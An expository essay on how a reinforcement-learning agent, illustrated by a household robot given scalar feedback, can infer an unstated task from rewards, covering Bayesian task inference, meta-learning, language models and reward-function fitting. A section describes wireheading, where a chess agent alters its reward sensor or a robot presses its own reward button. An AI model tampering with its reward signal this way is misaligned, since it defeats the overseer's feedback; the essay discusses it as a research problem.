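# Inferring what a reward signal means: learning a reward function from scalar feedback when the task is not specified

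## Reward signals, reward functions and tasks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns what to do by acting and then receiving a number, the reward. Nobody shows the agent the correct action, so it has only the rewards to learn from. Most work in the field treats reward as something to collect, so a good agent is one that earns a high total. A smaller body of work treats reward as information about a task that somebody has in mind but has not written down. The agent then has to infer the task from the rewards, and it can infer the wrong one.

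### A robot that receives a number

Suppose a household robot has to tidy a mug, a newspaper and an apple core. Each can be on the table, in the sink or in the bin. After every move the robot makes, its owner uses a handset to send it −1, 0 or +1. The robot gets no spoken instructions or demonstration.

A *state* is a description of the situation, complete enough for the problem at hand. Three things with three possible places each make 27 states, if we ignore where the robot is standing. An *action* here is moving one thing to one place, or doing nothing. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state, whether or not the owner would like the result. One example is to carry the mug to the sink if it is on the table, and otherwise do nothing.

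The usual mathematical model of this setup is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of the states, the actions, and the probabilities of each next state and each reward given the current state and action. If the robot fails to grip the mug one time in ten, the mug reaches the sink with probability 0.9 and stays on the table with probability 0.1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. The designer therefore has to include in the state any part of the past that affects them. If the owner's number also depends on whether anyone has read the newspaper yet, the state has to include "read" or "unread", and the flat then has 54 states.

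Some actions lead to reward only later, so the agent needs to estimate future reward. A *value function* gives, for each state, the total reward the agent can expect if it follows a given policy from that state on. The total usually discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward *k* steps away by γ^k, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a single reward of 1 with γ set to 0.99. The reward is worth 0.86 from fifteen steps away and 0.84 from seventeen, so the agent has a slight reason to take the shorter route. A state with a reward of 0 can still have a high value if a reward of 1 is one move away.

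The agent can learn these values as it goes. In temporal-difference learning, a standard method, the agent moves from state s to state s′, receives reward r, and corrects its estimate V(s):

V(s) ← V(s) + η(r + γV(s′) − V(s))

The bracketed term is the difference between the outcome and what the agent expected, and η sets how much one experience changes the estimate. Suppose every estimate starts at 0 and η is 0.1. The robot carries the mug to the sink and receives +1, so its estimate for the starting state rises to 0.1. If the same thing happens again and the estimate for the state the robot reaches is still 0, the estimate for the starting state rises to 0.19.

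### Signal and function

The *reward signal*, or observed reward, is the number the agent receives after an action. The *reward function* is a rule that assigns a number to every state, including states the agent has never been in. Many texts let the rule depend on the action too, but states are enough here. The robot receives the reward signal, which is whatever its owner types, but never the reward function.

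It is easy to underestimate how far apart these are. Suppose all three things start on the table. The robot carries the mug to the sink and receives +1. It drops the apple core in the bin and receives +1. Then it puts the newspaper in the bin and receives −1. Assume for now that the owner is grading the state of the flat and makes no mistakes. At least three quite ordinary tasks fit these numbers:

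| State of the flat | Number received | "Leave the newspaper on the table" | "Never bin the newspaper" | "Mug in the sink, newspaper out of the bin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug in sink, the rest on the table | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Mug in sink, core in bin, newspaper on table | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Mug in sink, core and newspaper in bin | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Everything on the table | none | +1 | +1 | −1 |
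| Mug and newspaper in sink, core in bin | none | −1 | +1 | +1 |

The tasks differ on states for which no number has arrived. They even differ on the state the robot began in, and so on whether it needed to do anything at all. There are 24 states without a number, and each could be worth −1, 0 or +1, so 3^24, or about 282 billion, reward functions match the owner's three numbers. Nearly all of them are implausible, but something other than those numbers has to rule them out. The question of whether the available evidence can single out one reward function is called *identifiability*.

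The robot could visit all 27 states in a flat this small, but a real flat has more arrangements than any robot will ever see. Replacing the table of values with a neural network doesn't solve this problem, because the network's output for an unseen state depends on which states it treats as similar, which the owner didn't specify.

Writers disagree about how the reward signal relates to the reward function. Murphy treats the reward function as the average of a signal that the environment sends out and that may vary at random. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that some texts treat the two as identical, while others treat the signal as limited and perhaps distorted information about a true reward function, which defines the real goals people have for the agent. I think this disagreement causes most of the confusion in this area, since both camps use the same words.

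### Two ways to read the signal

On the *constitutive reading*, the agent should maximise the reward signal itself. On the *evidential reading*, the signal is evidence about something else, which the agent should maximise instead. Both labels come from a forum comment by paul dfr.

Textbook reinforcement learning is constitutive. In the update rule above, r corrects V, which is an estimate of the future total of r. De Font-Reaulx (2026) writes in *Evidentialism about Reward* that r "teaches and is the target". The evidential version separates these two roles. A hidden quantity determines what each state is worth, and r is a possibly poor observation of it. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* similarly presents reward as the evidence from which people learn their own values. Both works are mainly concerned with people and other animals, but the distinction applies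 just as well to a robot with a handset.

Suppose the owner is on the phone and types −1 where she meant +1. On the constitutive reading, the state's reward is the −1 she typed, and there is no further fact for the robot to get wrong. On the evidential reading, the −1 is a misleading observation of the state's *true reward*, the number the state would get if the signal correctly reflected the intended task. Here the true reward is +1.

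An agent can be unsure about the reward function without being evidential. Murphy describes agents that keep probabilities over an unknown reward function and revise them after each reward. A simple one chooses between slot machines and counts how often each has paid. But such an agent is unsure about the average of the signal, and it tries to predict future payments so it can collect more of them. If a machine's broken display showed payments that never happened, the agent would learn to prefer that machine.

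The objection that this distinction is only verbal is correct for some agents. If an agent is certain that every number it receives equals the true reward, it behaves the same way under either reading, and de Font-Reaulx accepts that the standard Markov decision process is a special case of the evidential one. Once the agent allows that the signal might be wrong, the code differs, because the agent compares plans by summing estimated true rewards instead of predicted signals.

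The distinction between the reward signal and the task matters most when the agent can alter the signal. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a chess-playing agent that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. An agent of moderate ability will try to win, but a sufficiently capable one could work out how to make its reward sensor report 1 whatever happens on the board. If it has an 80% chance of winning and a 20% chance of losing, playing on has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, while altering the sensor gives 1. An agent that maximises the signal and knows about both options will therefore alter the sensor. This is *wireheading*: obtaining high reward by interfering with the signal instead of doing the task. The household robot would be wireheading if it took the handset and pressed +1 repeatedly.

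The chess thought experiment has force because the agent has not malfunctioned and does exactly what the maximisation rule requires. On the evidential reading, a +1 the robot typed itself carries no information about where the newspaper should go, but this answers the problem only if the robot treats its own presses differently from the owner's. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent which uses the reward to learn about the true goal, but takes every observed reward at face value, has the same incentive to wirehead as an ordinary agent. Their remedy, value reinforcement learning, restricts which actions the agent may take.

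### Tasks the designer does not know

*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* gives a practical argument for communicating goals through a numerical reward signal. A designer could build the goal into the agent, but then each agent has only one goal. Someone could explain the goal in words, but only to an agent with a good command of language. The paper therefore proposes a signal with the simplest possible meaning, namely how good the agent's current situation is. It then makes maximising that signal the agent's goal, so that the goal is "in a sense" fixed, while the circumstances in which rewards arrive define the goal in the broader sense. The argument for using a signal does not depend on making its maximisation the agent's goal. It gives someone who wants to communicate many different tasks a reason to send numbers, but leaves open what the receiver should do with them.

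Developmental robotics, which models robot learning on how children and animals grow up, started from the case where the task is unknown. In *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals* (January 2001), Weng, McClelland and colleagues compared two ways of making a robot. In the traditional way, an engineer starts from a task that the engineer understands and the machine does not, designs a representation for that task, and writes a program around it. Any learning only adjusts parameters within that representation. In the developmental way, the engineer designs a body suited to the robot's surroundings and a general learning program, then switches the robot on for people to raise. They write that such a program cannot be specific to a task because "the tasks are unknown at the time of programming". The programmer doesn't know what future owners will want to teach the robot.

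Lecture slides from Michigan State University express the contrast between traditional and developmental design in two formulas. Traditional design is A = H(Ec, T), where a human H produces an agent A from the ecological conditions Ec and a task T. Developmental design is A = H(Ec), where the designer is not given a task. The slides exclude some trivial cases, such as a thermostat or a robot that performs a certain task at a certain temperature, because these only switch between behaviours that the programmer has already chosen.

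Weng and colleagues built a robot called SAIL. After people pushed it along the corridors of a large building, it could find its own way in similar places. People also showed it toys and guided its hand, and it learned to recognise the toys and reach for them. For other behaviours, a "robot-sitter" let it explore and pressed a "good" or "bad" button, which is very close to our example of the owner with the handset. However, the article presents the buttons as a way to encourage and discourage behaviour, and describes no step in which SAIL infers what the person pressing them wants. It also gives no success rates. The article is good evidence that people had posed the problem clearly a quarter of a century ago, but it provides little evidence about how to solve it.

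"The designer has not specified the task" means that the program contains neither a reward function for the task nor a target policy when the designer finishes it. Somebody may still know the task, as the owner of the flat does. Many formal treatments merge the designer and the owner into one person. The main results of *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), on when a reward can express a goal, assume a single party that both holds the preferences and does the maximising. The paper then turns to the case it describes as common in practice, where a designer has a purpose in mind for a separate learning agent. The household robot example adds an owner to that pair.

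A designer who knows the task can also fail to specify it. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) describe a designer who writes a reward function with certain training situations in mind. The function works in those situations but may fail in others, such as on a new type of terrain. They propose that the agent treat the written function as an observation about what the designer wants. Their agent has a complete reward function, but has reason to doubt it outside the training situations. The household robot has less to work with, since it has only three numbers and no reward function.

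### Beliefs about the task

An agent that treats rewards as evidence about its task must represent several possible tasks and favour some over others. It usually does this by assigning each task a probability. The literature calls these probabilities beliefs, although they need be nothing more than stored numbers.

The *prior* is the probability the agent gives each task before it sees any reward. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed reward if a given task were the right one. The *posterior* is the probability the agent gives each task after it sees the reward. The agent calculates the posterior by multiplying each task's prior by its likelihood, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one.

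Suppose the robot in the flat starts with the three tasks in the table and a fourth, "put everything in the bin". The strictest likelihood, which Everitt and Hutter use, is 1 if the task assigns exactly the observed number to the state and 0 otherwise. The first +1, which arrived when the mug was in the sink and the bin was still empty, eliminates "put everything in the bin". The other three tasks match every number so far, so their relative probabilities stay the same. To distinguish between them, the robot could put everything back on the table and wait for the owner's number. A −1 would leave only "mug in the sink, newspaper out of the bin", and a +1 would eliminate that task. If the likelihood allowed for the owner sometimes mistyping, "put everything in the bin" would remain possible, with a reduced probability.

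A designer who does not know the task still has to supply both the prior and the likelihood. If the prior leaves out the task the owner has in mind, the robot cannot infer it from any sequence of numbers. The likelihood specifies what the signal means. If the owner had been grading the robot's last move rather than the state of the flat, the same three numbers would support different conclusions. According to De Font-Reaulx, the posterior settles on the truth when the agent's model is well specified and the evidence is not systematically misleading. A robot that misunderstands what its owner is grading has a misspecified model, and more numbers may only make it more confident in the wrong task.

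## Working out the task from observed rewards

Suppose the household robot finds a blue cup and several red ones on the table. Its designer has given it three candidate tasks with prior probabilities: "put cups in the sink" (0.5), "put blue things in the sink" (0.3) and "make the person smile" (0.2). The person in the third task is the owner, who now uses the handset to send either +1 or nothing. The robot puts the blue cup in the sink and receives +1.

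To learn from that number, the robot needs a likelihood for each task. The designer assumes that the owner rewards a correct move nine times in ten and a wrong one once in ten. The blue cup belongs in the sink under both sink tasks, so each gets a likelihood of 0.9. For "make the person smile", the designer guesses that the owner is pleased enough by any cup in the sink to press the button six times in ten, which gives 0.6. Multiplying priors by likelihoods gives 0.45, 0.27 and 0.12. Dividing each by their sum, 0.84, gives posteriors of about 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14.

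Then the robot puts a red cup in the sink and receives nothing. The posteriors from the blue cup now serve as priors, and the likelihoods are the chances of receiving nothing:

| Candidate task | Prior | Chance of +1 for the blue cup | After the blue cup | Chance of nothing for the red cup | After the red cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put cups in the sink | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| Put blue things in the sink | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
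| Make the person smile | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.4 | 0.14 |

For any number of rewards, the rule is:

P(task | states, rewards) ∝ P(task) × P(r₁ | s₁, task) × P(r₂ | s₂, task) × …

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". For a single reward, Everitt and Hutter write C(u | s, r) = C(u)C(r | s, u) / C(r | s), where u is a candidate utility function, their term for a possible true reward function. The denominator is the probability of that reward averaged over all the candidates, which was 0.84 for the blue cup. A task's probability rises if the observed reward was more likely under that task than on average, and falls if it was less likely. For the red cup, the average was 0.4, the same as the reward's probability under "make the person smile", so that task's probability did not change.

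The blue cup raised the probabilities of both sink tasks by the same factor, so the odds between them stayed at five to three. After ten rewarded blue cups in a row, the probabilities would be 0.62, 0.37 and less than 0.01. The robot would have nearly ruled out the smile but learned nothing about whether colour matters. One red cup was far more informative because the two sink tasks give different rewards for red cups.

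### What the answer depends on

Together, the two cups provide evidence favouring "blue things" over "cups" by nine to one, whatever the prior, but the robot's conclusion also depends on its priors. If the designer had thought "cups" by far the most likely task and set the priors at 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the same evidence would have left "cups" ahead, at about 0.61 against 0.30 for "blue things". The robot would have kept putting red cups in the sink, which would have been the right choice given its beliefs.

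The likelihoods matter as much as the priors. A designer might keep the original priors but expect the owner's attention to wander, so that even a correctly placed red cup earns nothing half the time. Raising that probability from 0.1 to 0.5 brings the two sink tasks almost level, at 0.44 for "cups" and 0.47 for "blue things", even though the robot has seen the same events. A fuller treatment would derive the likelihoods from a model of how the owner teaches.

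Because none of the likelihoods is zero, the robot can recover from a misleading reward. If it tries another red cup and earns +1, the probability of "cups" rises from 0.13 to 0.43, "blue things" drops to 0.26 and "make the person smile" rises to 0.31. If the designer had given "cups" a likelihood of zero for the unrewarded red cup, no later reward could have raised its probability above zero. Multiplying the likelihoods also assumes that, for a given task and state, one reward carries no information about the next. This assumption fails if the owner gets bored and puts the handset down for the evening, and the robot would then count each silence as new evidence against whatever it was doing.

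The rule does not include how the robot chose its actions. Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019) prove in *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* that the posterior depends on what happened and not on the policy that produced it, because an agent that doesn't know the task cannot reveal it through its choice of actions. A robot can therefore learn from rewards that another robot collected in the same flat.

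### Choosing an action under several possible tasks

These probabilities don't tell the robot what to do next. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed a rule for an agent in this position. In slightly simplified notation, the agent picks the action a with the highest value of

Σ_h P(h | past, a) × Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h)

Here h is a complete history of what the agent does and observes during its run. P(h | past, a) is the probability of that history if the agent takes action a now. Each U is a candidate utility function, which in Dewey's version scores whole histories instead of single states, and P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right one given h. The agent scores each possible future under every candidate, weights the scores by how probable each candidate would be given that future, and averages over futures.

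The forum post *value learners and wireheading* motivates the proposal with a drone that can deliver a sandwich to someone at work or at home. If a message asking for home delivery arrives while the drone is on its way, the message should change which delivery counts as a success. In Dewey's formula it does, because P(U | h) depends on the whole history, including the message.

Dewey's formula doesn't specify where P(U | h) comes from. Everitt and Hutter class the proposal among those that are "speculative or vague", and their own use of rewards and Bayes' rule is one way to specify it. *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning*, another forum post, gives a more permissive definition. Given a finite set of candidate reward functions, it counts as a reward-learning process any rule that turns a complete history into probabilities over that set. The history could contain question-and-answer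 sessions or observations of human behaviour. Even a rule that always gave "make the person smile" a probability of one would satisfy this definition, so what the agent learns depends on which rule the designer picks.

Dewey's formula also shows why an uncertain agent should sometimes act just to learn what the task is. After the blue cup, the probabilities were 0.54 for "cups", 0.32 for "blue things" and 0.14 for "make the person smile". Suppose there are now ten red cups on the table, and moving one to the sink earns +1 if the task is "cups", −2 if it is "blue things" and 0 if it is "make the person smile". Moving one red cup is then worth about −0.1 on average (0.54 − 0.64). An agent that considered only the next cup would leave all ten on the table and score 0.

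An agent that looks further ahead considers two outcomes. With probability 0.6, the first red cup earns +1. "Cups" then rises to 0.80, "blue things" falls to 0.05, and each of the other nine cups is worth about 0.70. With probability 0.4, the first cup earns nothing, and the robot leaves the rest alone. The plan is worth −0.11 + 0.6 × 9 × 0.70, or about 3.65. The robot should therefore accept the expected loss of 0.11 on the first cup, because the owner's answer tells it what to do with the other nine. If there were only one red cup, the robot would have no use for the answer and should leave the cup on the table.

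The robot cannot expect the test to raise the probability of any particular task. Before it moves, the probability of "cups" has a 0.6 chance of rising to 0.80 and a 0.4 chance of falling to 0.13, which averages to its current value of 0.54. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk. Deciding to look inside shouldn't tell you whether there is any, but seeing the milk should. This would not hold for an agent that could choose which answer it gets, and Dewey's formula alone does not stop such an agent from steering its future beliefs towards tasks that are easy to satisfy.

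### Training an agent to do the inference

A designer can list three tasks in a table, but cannot list every chore in every home or write down a likelihood for each. Meta-reinforcement learning avoids this problem by training an agent on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the term *task inference* for the approach in which the agent works out a posterior over tasks from what it has seen so far.

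Humplik and colleagues built an agent with two networks. A "belief network" predicts the task from the states, actions and rewards so far, and a policy network uses that prediction to choose actions. At the start of each training episode, the training program draws a task at random and hides it from the agent. The program corrects the belief network by comparing its predictions with the task that was drawn. The agent doesn't need these corrections after training.

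A count shows why this teaches the network Bayes' rule. Suppose there are 1,000 training episodes in simulated flats, 500 with the task "cups", 300 with "blue things" and 200 with "make the person smile", and the robot always starts with the blue cup. It earns +1 in 450, 270 and 120 of them respectively, or 840 in all. The training penalises the network for giving the correct task a low probability, and the average penalty is lowest when the network reports the true proportions. The task was "cups" in 450 of the 840 rewarded episodes, or 0.54, which matches the hand calculation. The network learns the prior, which nobody wrote down, from how often each task appears in training, and the likelihoods from how often each task leads to a reward. A task that never appears in training therefore gets a probability of about zero.

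In Numpad, the hardest environment in the paper, a simulated ball must roll over the tiles of a three-by-three grid in an unknown order. It earns +1 the first time it completes each further part of the sequence, and the tiles light up while it is on the right path, so reward is not the only evidence. Humplik and colleagues trained on 90% of the 704 possible sequences and kept the rest for testing. In every allowed sequence, each tile is next to the one before it, and the belief network learned this. Once the ball had found that the sequence began at the lower left and continued to the bottom centre, the network put its probability for the third tile on the neighbouring ones. Even with more than 600 training sequences, the agents did not fully generalise to the test sequences.

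*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) removed the need for the right answers. An encoder compresses the agent's experience so far into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers that represent the task. From those numbers, a decoder learns to predict the rewards and states of the whole episode, including the part that hasn't happened yet. The decoder can only predict these well if the encoder captures whatever distinguishes one task from another. The policy uses the encoder's output to choose actions.

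One test of VariBAD uses a five-by-five grid with a hidden goal. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and receives +1 on the goal and −0.1 on every other cell. It returns to the start after each 15-step episode, and the goal stays in the same place for several episodes. Each −0.1 from a new cell rules that cell out and makes the remaining ones slightly more probable, so the ideal strategy is to search the unvisited cells and remember where the goal was. From the second episode on, an ideal Bayesian agent does as well as an agent that already knows where the goal is. VariBAD, averaged over 20 training runs, did as well from the third.

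A simpler method, *posterior sampling*, needed six episodes. It draws one task at random from the posterior, acts as if that task were certainly correct, and updates afterwards. On the grid, it walks straight to one guessed cell, often over cells it has already ruled out. Posterior sampling still appeals to designers because planning for one task is much easier than planning for all of them at once. That ideal calculation is feasible only in the smallest problems.

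These results show that a network can learn to infer a hidden task from rewards and explore sensibly while doing so. Neither agent fits the evidential reading, though, because both, like the one choosing between slot machines, learn about the task only to collect more observed reward. Some of the experiments include noisy rewards, but in none of them does anyone send a reward that misrepresents the task, and no agent can tamper with the signal. The inference also works only for the kinds of task the agent trained on. Zintgraf and colleagues expect that on other kinds of task the inference would be wrong and the policy would not be able to use the result properly.

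### Language models and rewards in their context

A large language model trains on a far wider range of tasks than a five-by-five grid can offer. *SkillGen* (2025) sets out a theory, due to Xie and colleagues, of how such a model can adapt to examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. On this theory, the model treats the text so far, C, as evidence about a hidden task φ, and its prediction averages over the possible tasks:

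p(y | x, C) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | C) dφ

Here x is the current question and y is the answer. The training text is a mixture of many tasks, and each task's share of the mixture is its prior. This is the same count as in the 1,000 simulated flats, except that nobody chose the mixture with the owner's chores in mind, and nobody can read the priors directly from it.

The theory covers examples in general. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can use bare numbers by showing them their own earlier attempts at a problem, each followed by the word "Reward" and a number. In the Game of 24, the model has to combine four given numbers with arithmetic to make 24. After 50 attempts, GPT-4.1 solved 90% of the problems, compared with 49% when the experimenters generated independent attempts and picked the best. Performance fell when they set every reward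 to zero, so the model was using the rewards.

That is good evidence that a model can improve from scalar rewards, but weak evidence that it can infer a task. The prompt explained the game, and GPT-4.1 itself produced the rewards by judging how promising each step looked. Another of their tests comes closer, because it had models write abstracts for papers that appeared after their training data ended, so they could not have known the right text. The overlap with the real abstract kept rising over 200 attempts, while picking the best of many independent attempts soon stopped helping. The models knew they had to write an abstract, and they learned from the rewards which abstract to write.

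*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) reports that its models predict the final reward of a partly written answer much more accurately when they can see other attempts at the same problem together with their rewards. The attempts carry information about both the reward function and how the model that wrote them tends to reason, so the gain doesn't come only from learning about the reward function.

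*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) uses a game very close to the problem of the cups. A player rewrites a short paragraph to satisfy an unstated criterion and receives only +1 or −1 as feedback. In the paper's example, the player puts a remark about the nice weather in the past tense and gets −1, then adds a dash and a clause about going to the beach and gets +1. The player concludes that the criterion is to use a dash, but the rewritten paragraph is also longer than the original and mentions a place. The +1 is consistent with all three criteria, so the player needs a prior to choose the dash.

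The language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 300 of these dialogues, and the script fixed when the player would discover the criterion, so they don't measure how often a model would discover it. When a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, processed the dialogues, the researchers found a direction in its internal activity that separates the text before the criterion is satisfied from the text after it. The direction also worked well for 25 criteria that they had not used to find it. The model therefore encodes something like whether the current attempt is on the right track, which an agent would need to use the rewards.

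Some researchers have the agent write out its inference. In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) implement posterior sampling with three language models. The first keeps a written summary of what the agent knows about the task and how sure it is. The second reads the summary and proposes one specific hypothesis, and the third acts as if that hypothesis were true. In the word game Wordle, the hypothesis is a five-letter word. The designer writes the prior in ordinary language, which helps if they can describe likely tasks but can't put a probability on each. However, the summary only approximates a posterior, and the method assumes that the prior covers the true task. Results also depend on the quality of the models. In one environment with random outcomes, the agent's losses from imperfect choices kept growing steadily with GPT-4o, but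 with o1-mini they were about as low as those of the classic algorithm.

Language models do not explore well by default, but training can improve this. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave a small model up to three attempts at each problem and credited early actions with the rewards of later attempts. An unsuccessful first attempt could therefore earn credit if it revealed something useful, as the first red cup did. Success rates were higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning by 11 percentage points in the puzzle game Sokoban, 14 in MineSweeper and 19 in a shopping task. The prompts described these tasks, so the model was exploring to find out how to reach a known goal.

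*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a set of simple video games that come with no stated objective or instructions, so the player has to discover what counts as winning. The main feedback is that a level ends when the player completes it. Exploring lowers the score, because the score for a level falls with the square of the number of actions. A player that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit.

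In spring 2026, models were very bad at this. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7 in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Some of the errors seem to come from bad priors. The models kept mistaking the new games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Frogger, and GPT-5.5 played a game about key combinations as if it were Breakout. In another game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while acting on a wrong theory of what a click did. The level rewarded the wrong theory as well as the right one, just as the blue cup rewarded both sink tasks. Opus 4.7 then became more committed to its theory and never recovered on the second level, where the theory failed.

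Later in 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7% when it could keep only its own notes between steps, and 99.9% when the surrounding software also preserved its reasoning. In the second setup, at its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. At least one language model can therefore now find the unstated goals in these games.

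The games make the inference easier in one respect, because the same action in the same situation always has the same result. *Memento 3* (2026), which describes another agent for these games, relies on this to use the same kind of all-or-nothing likelihood as Everitt and Hutter. That likelihood would be too strict if the rewards came from an owner who sometimes forgets to press the button.

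## Tying rewards to states to build a reward function

A robot that uses Bayes' rule to infer its task needs a list of candidate tasks. A robot can avoid needing this list by fitting one function to the states it has been in and the rewards it received there. The function then assigns a reward to any state, including states the robot has only simulated and states it reaches while the owner is out.

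### Fitting the function

The designer first chooses *features*, which are numbers that describe a state. Suppose the robot records three. The first, x₁, is 1 if the mug is in the sink, x₂ is 1 if the table is bare, and x₃ is 1 if the apple core is on the floor. Each is 0 otherwise. The simplest predictor of reward gives every feature a weight and adds up the results:

r̂(s) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

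Fitting it means finding the weights with the smallest total squared error:

L(w) = Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̂(sᵢ))²

Here rᵢ is the number the robot received in state sᵢ. Minimizing the squared error implicitly chooses a likelihood. The weights with the smallest squared error make the observed rewards most probable if the owner's errors follow a bell curve of the same width in every state.

Suppose the robot has received three numbers. Until now, only the mug has stood on the table, so the table has been bare exactly when the mug was in the sink.

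| State | x₁, x₂, x₃ | Number received | "Mug in the sink" (weights 1, 0, −1) | "Bare table" (weights 0, 1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug on table | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mug in sink | 1, 1, 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Mug in sink, core on floor | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mug in sink, newspaper on table | 1, 0, 0 | none | +1 | 0 |
| Mug in bin | 0, 1, 0 | none | 0 | +1 |

Both functions have a squared error of zero, and so does any other with w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₃ = −1. Another hundred evenings of the same kind would not show which one is right. The usual fitting method, gradient descent, typically starts with small or zero weights and repeatedly moves them in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If the weights start at zero, w₁ and w₂ always change by the same amount, because x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and they end at 0.5 each. The robot then predicts 0.5 for a mug in the bin and 0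 for a mug on the table, so it will throw the mug away if the sink is blocked.

New rewards can correct the function. After each number, the robot adjusts the weights:

w ← w + η(r − r̂(s))x

x is the list of features, and η has the same role as in temporal-difference learning. Suppose the owner leaves a newspaper on the table while the mug is in the sink, and sends +1. The robot predicts 0.5, so the error is 0.5. With η at 0.5, w₁ rises to 0.75 and w₂ stays at 0.5 because its feature is 0. On the next ordinary evening, the robot predicts 1.25, receives +1, and lowers both weights by 0.125, to 0.625 and 0.375. If the two kinds of evening keep alternating, the weights approach 1 and 0.

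A posterior over tasks would show that the question is open before the newspaper turns up, but a single fitted function doesn't. A substitute that takes less computation is to fit several functions from different starting weights. A function that starts with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 keeps those weights, as does one that starts with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, so the two predict different rewards for the mug in the bin. Such differences show the designer where the robot lacks evidence. They don't reveal a fault that affects every reward, such as a broken handset, because all the functions would then be fitted to the handset's behaviour instead of the state of the flat.

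### Which earlier state earned the reward

In this example, the robot received each number while in the state that the number was about. Suppose instead that the robot carries the mug to the sink, waters the plant and dusts a shelf before the owner comes home and sends +1. The *credit-assignment problem* is deciding which of these steps earned the reward.

The standard answer is to discount. With γ at 0.9, dusting gets a credit of 1, watering 0.9 and the mug 0.81. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) points out that discounting amounts to a prior in favour of recent actions, whatever their relevance. This prior is strong over long periods. Even with γ at 0.99, an action 500 steps before the reward gets less than 1% of the credit.

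*RUDDER* (2018) trains a network to predict the total reward from the whole sequence of states and actions, then divides the reward among the steps that contribute to the prediction. If the robot's prediction for the evening rises from 0 to 0.8 when the mug reaches the sink, to 0.9 after the watering and to 1 after the dusting, the three steps could receive 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* also moves reward to earlier steps while keeping the total the same, but it uses a graph of which events explain which. *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021) splits the reward at each step into contributions from earlier states. According to *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), that method assumes that a single earlier state and action produced the final reward. This would suit an owner who cares only about the mug, but not one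 who also wants the plant watered.

If the robot does the same three chores every evening, it cannot work out how to divide the reward among them by fitting alone, for the same reason that it could not separate the mug from the bare table. It has to skip the dusting on some evenings to learn how much of the reward depends on it.

Redistributed rewards can also mislead an agent that uses them in a new environment. An optimal redistribution in *RUDDER* leaves the best policies unchanged, which is enough for collecting reward in the same environment, but it doesn't show whether the owner wanted a step for its own sake. Suppose she wants clean mugs and the robot assigns reward to opening the dishwasher. This does little harm in her flat, but in another flat, where the dishwasher is empty, the robot may open it anyway.

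### Reward predictors in planning agents

Agents that plan ahead need to score states they have never visited, so many of them learn a reward predictor. A well-known example is MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. Unlike the earlier program AlphaZero, MuZero was not given the rules of Go, chess and shogi, but it matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in all three.

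MuZero converts its recent observations into a *hidden state*, a list of numbers that serve as features. A second network takes the hidden state and a possible action, and produces a predicted reward and the next hidden state. By repeating this step, MuZero can search through sequences of moves it never makes. Training adjusts all the networks together to reduce

Σₖ [ lʳ(u, r) + lᵛ(z, v) + lᵖ(π, p) ] + c‖θ‖²

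where the sum runs over the current step and five imagined ones. The first term compares the predicted reward r with the observed reward u, and in board games it is a squared error. The second compares the predicted value v with a target z, and the third compares the predicted policy p with the policy π that the search recommends. The last term keeps the network's parameters θ small.

The targets show how a reward predictor differs from a value function. The reward target is just the number that arrived. For Atari games, the value target adds up n discounted rewards and an estimate ν of everything after them:

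z = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₙ + γⁿν

All of these depend on what the agent does next. In the flat, a mug on the table has a value close to 1 only because the robot is about to carry it to the sink. If its gripper breaks, that value drops to 0, while a mug in the sink is still worth 1 to the owner. A robot that kept only a value function would mix up what she wants with what it can currently do. With a reward function, it can recalculate the values after the breakdown.

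MuZero learns its features only from rewards, values and policies. Dreamer, a series of agents that also learn a model of their environment, learns them mostly by reconstructing its observations. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) found this by preventing either the rewards and values or the reconstruction from shaping the features. An agent of this kind can learn what mugs and tables look like before its owner sends it any numbers. The owner's few numbers then only have to connect existing features to reward.

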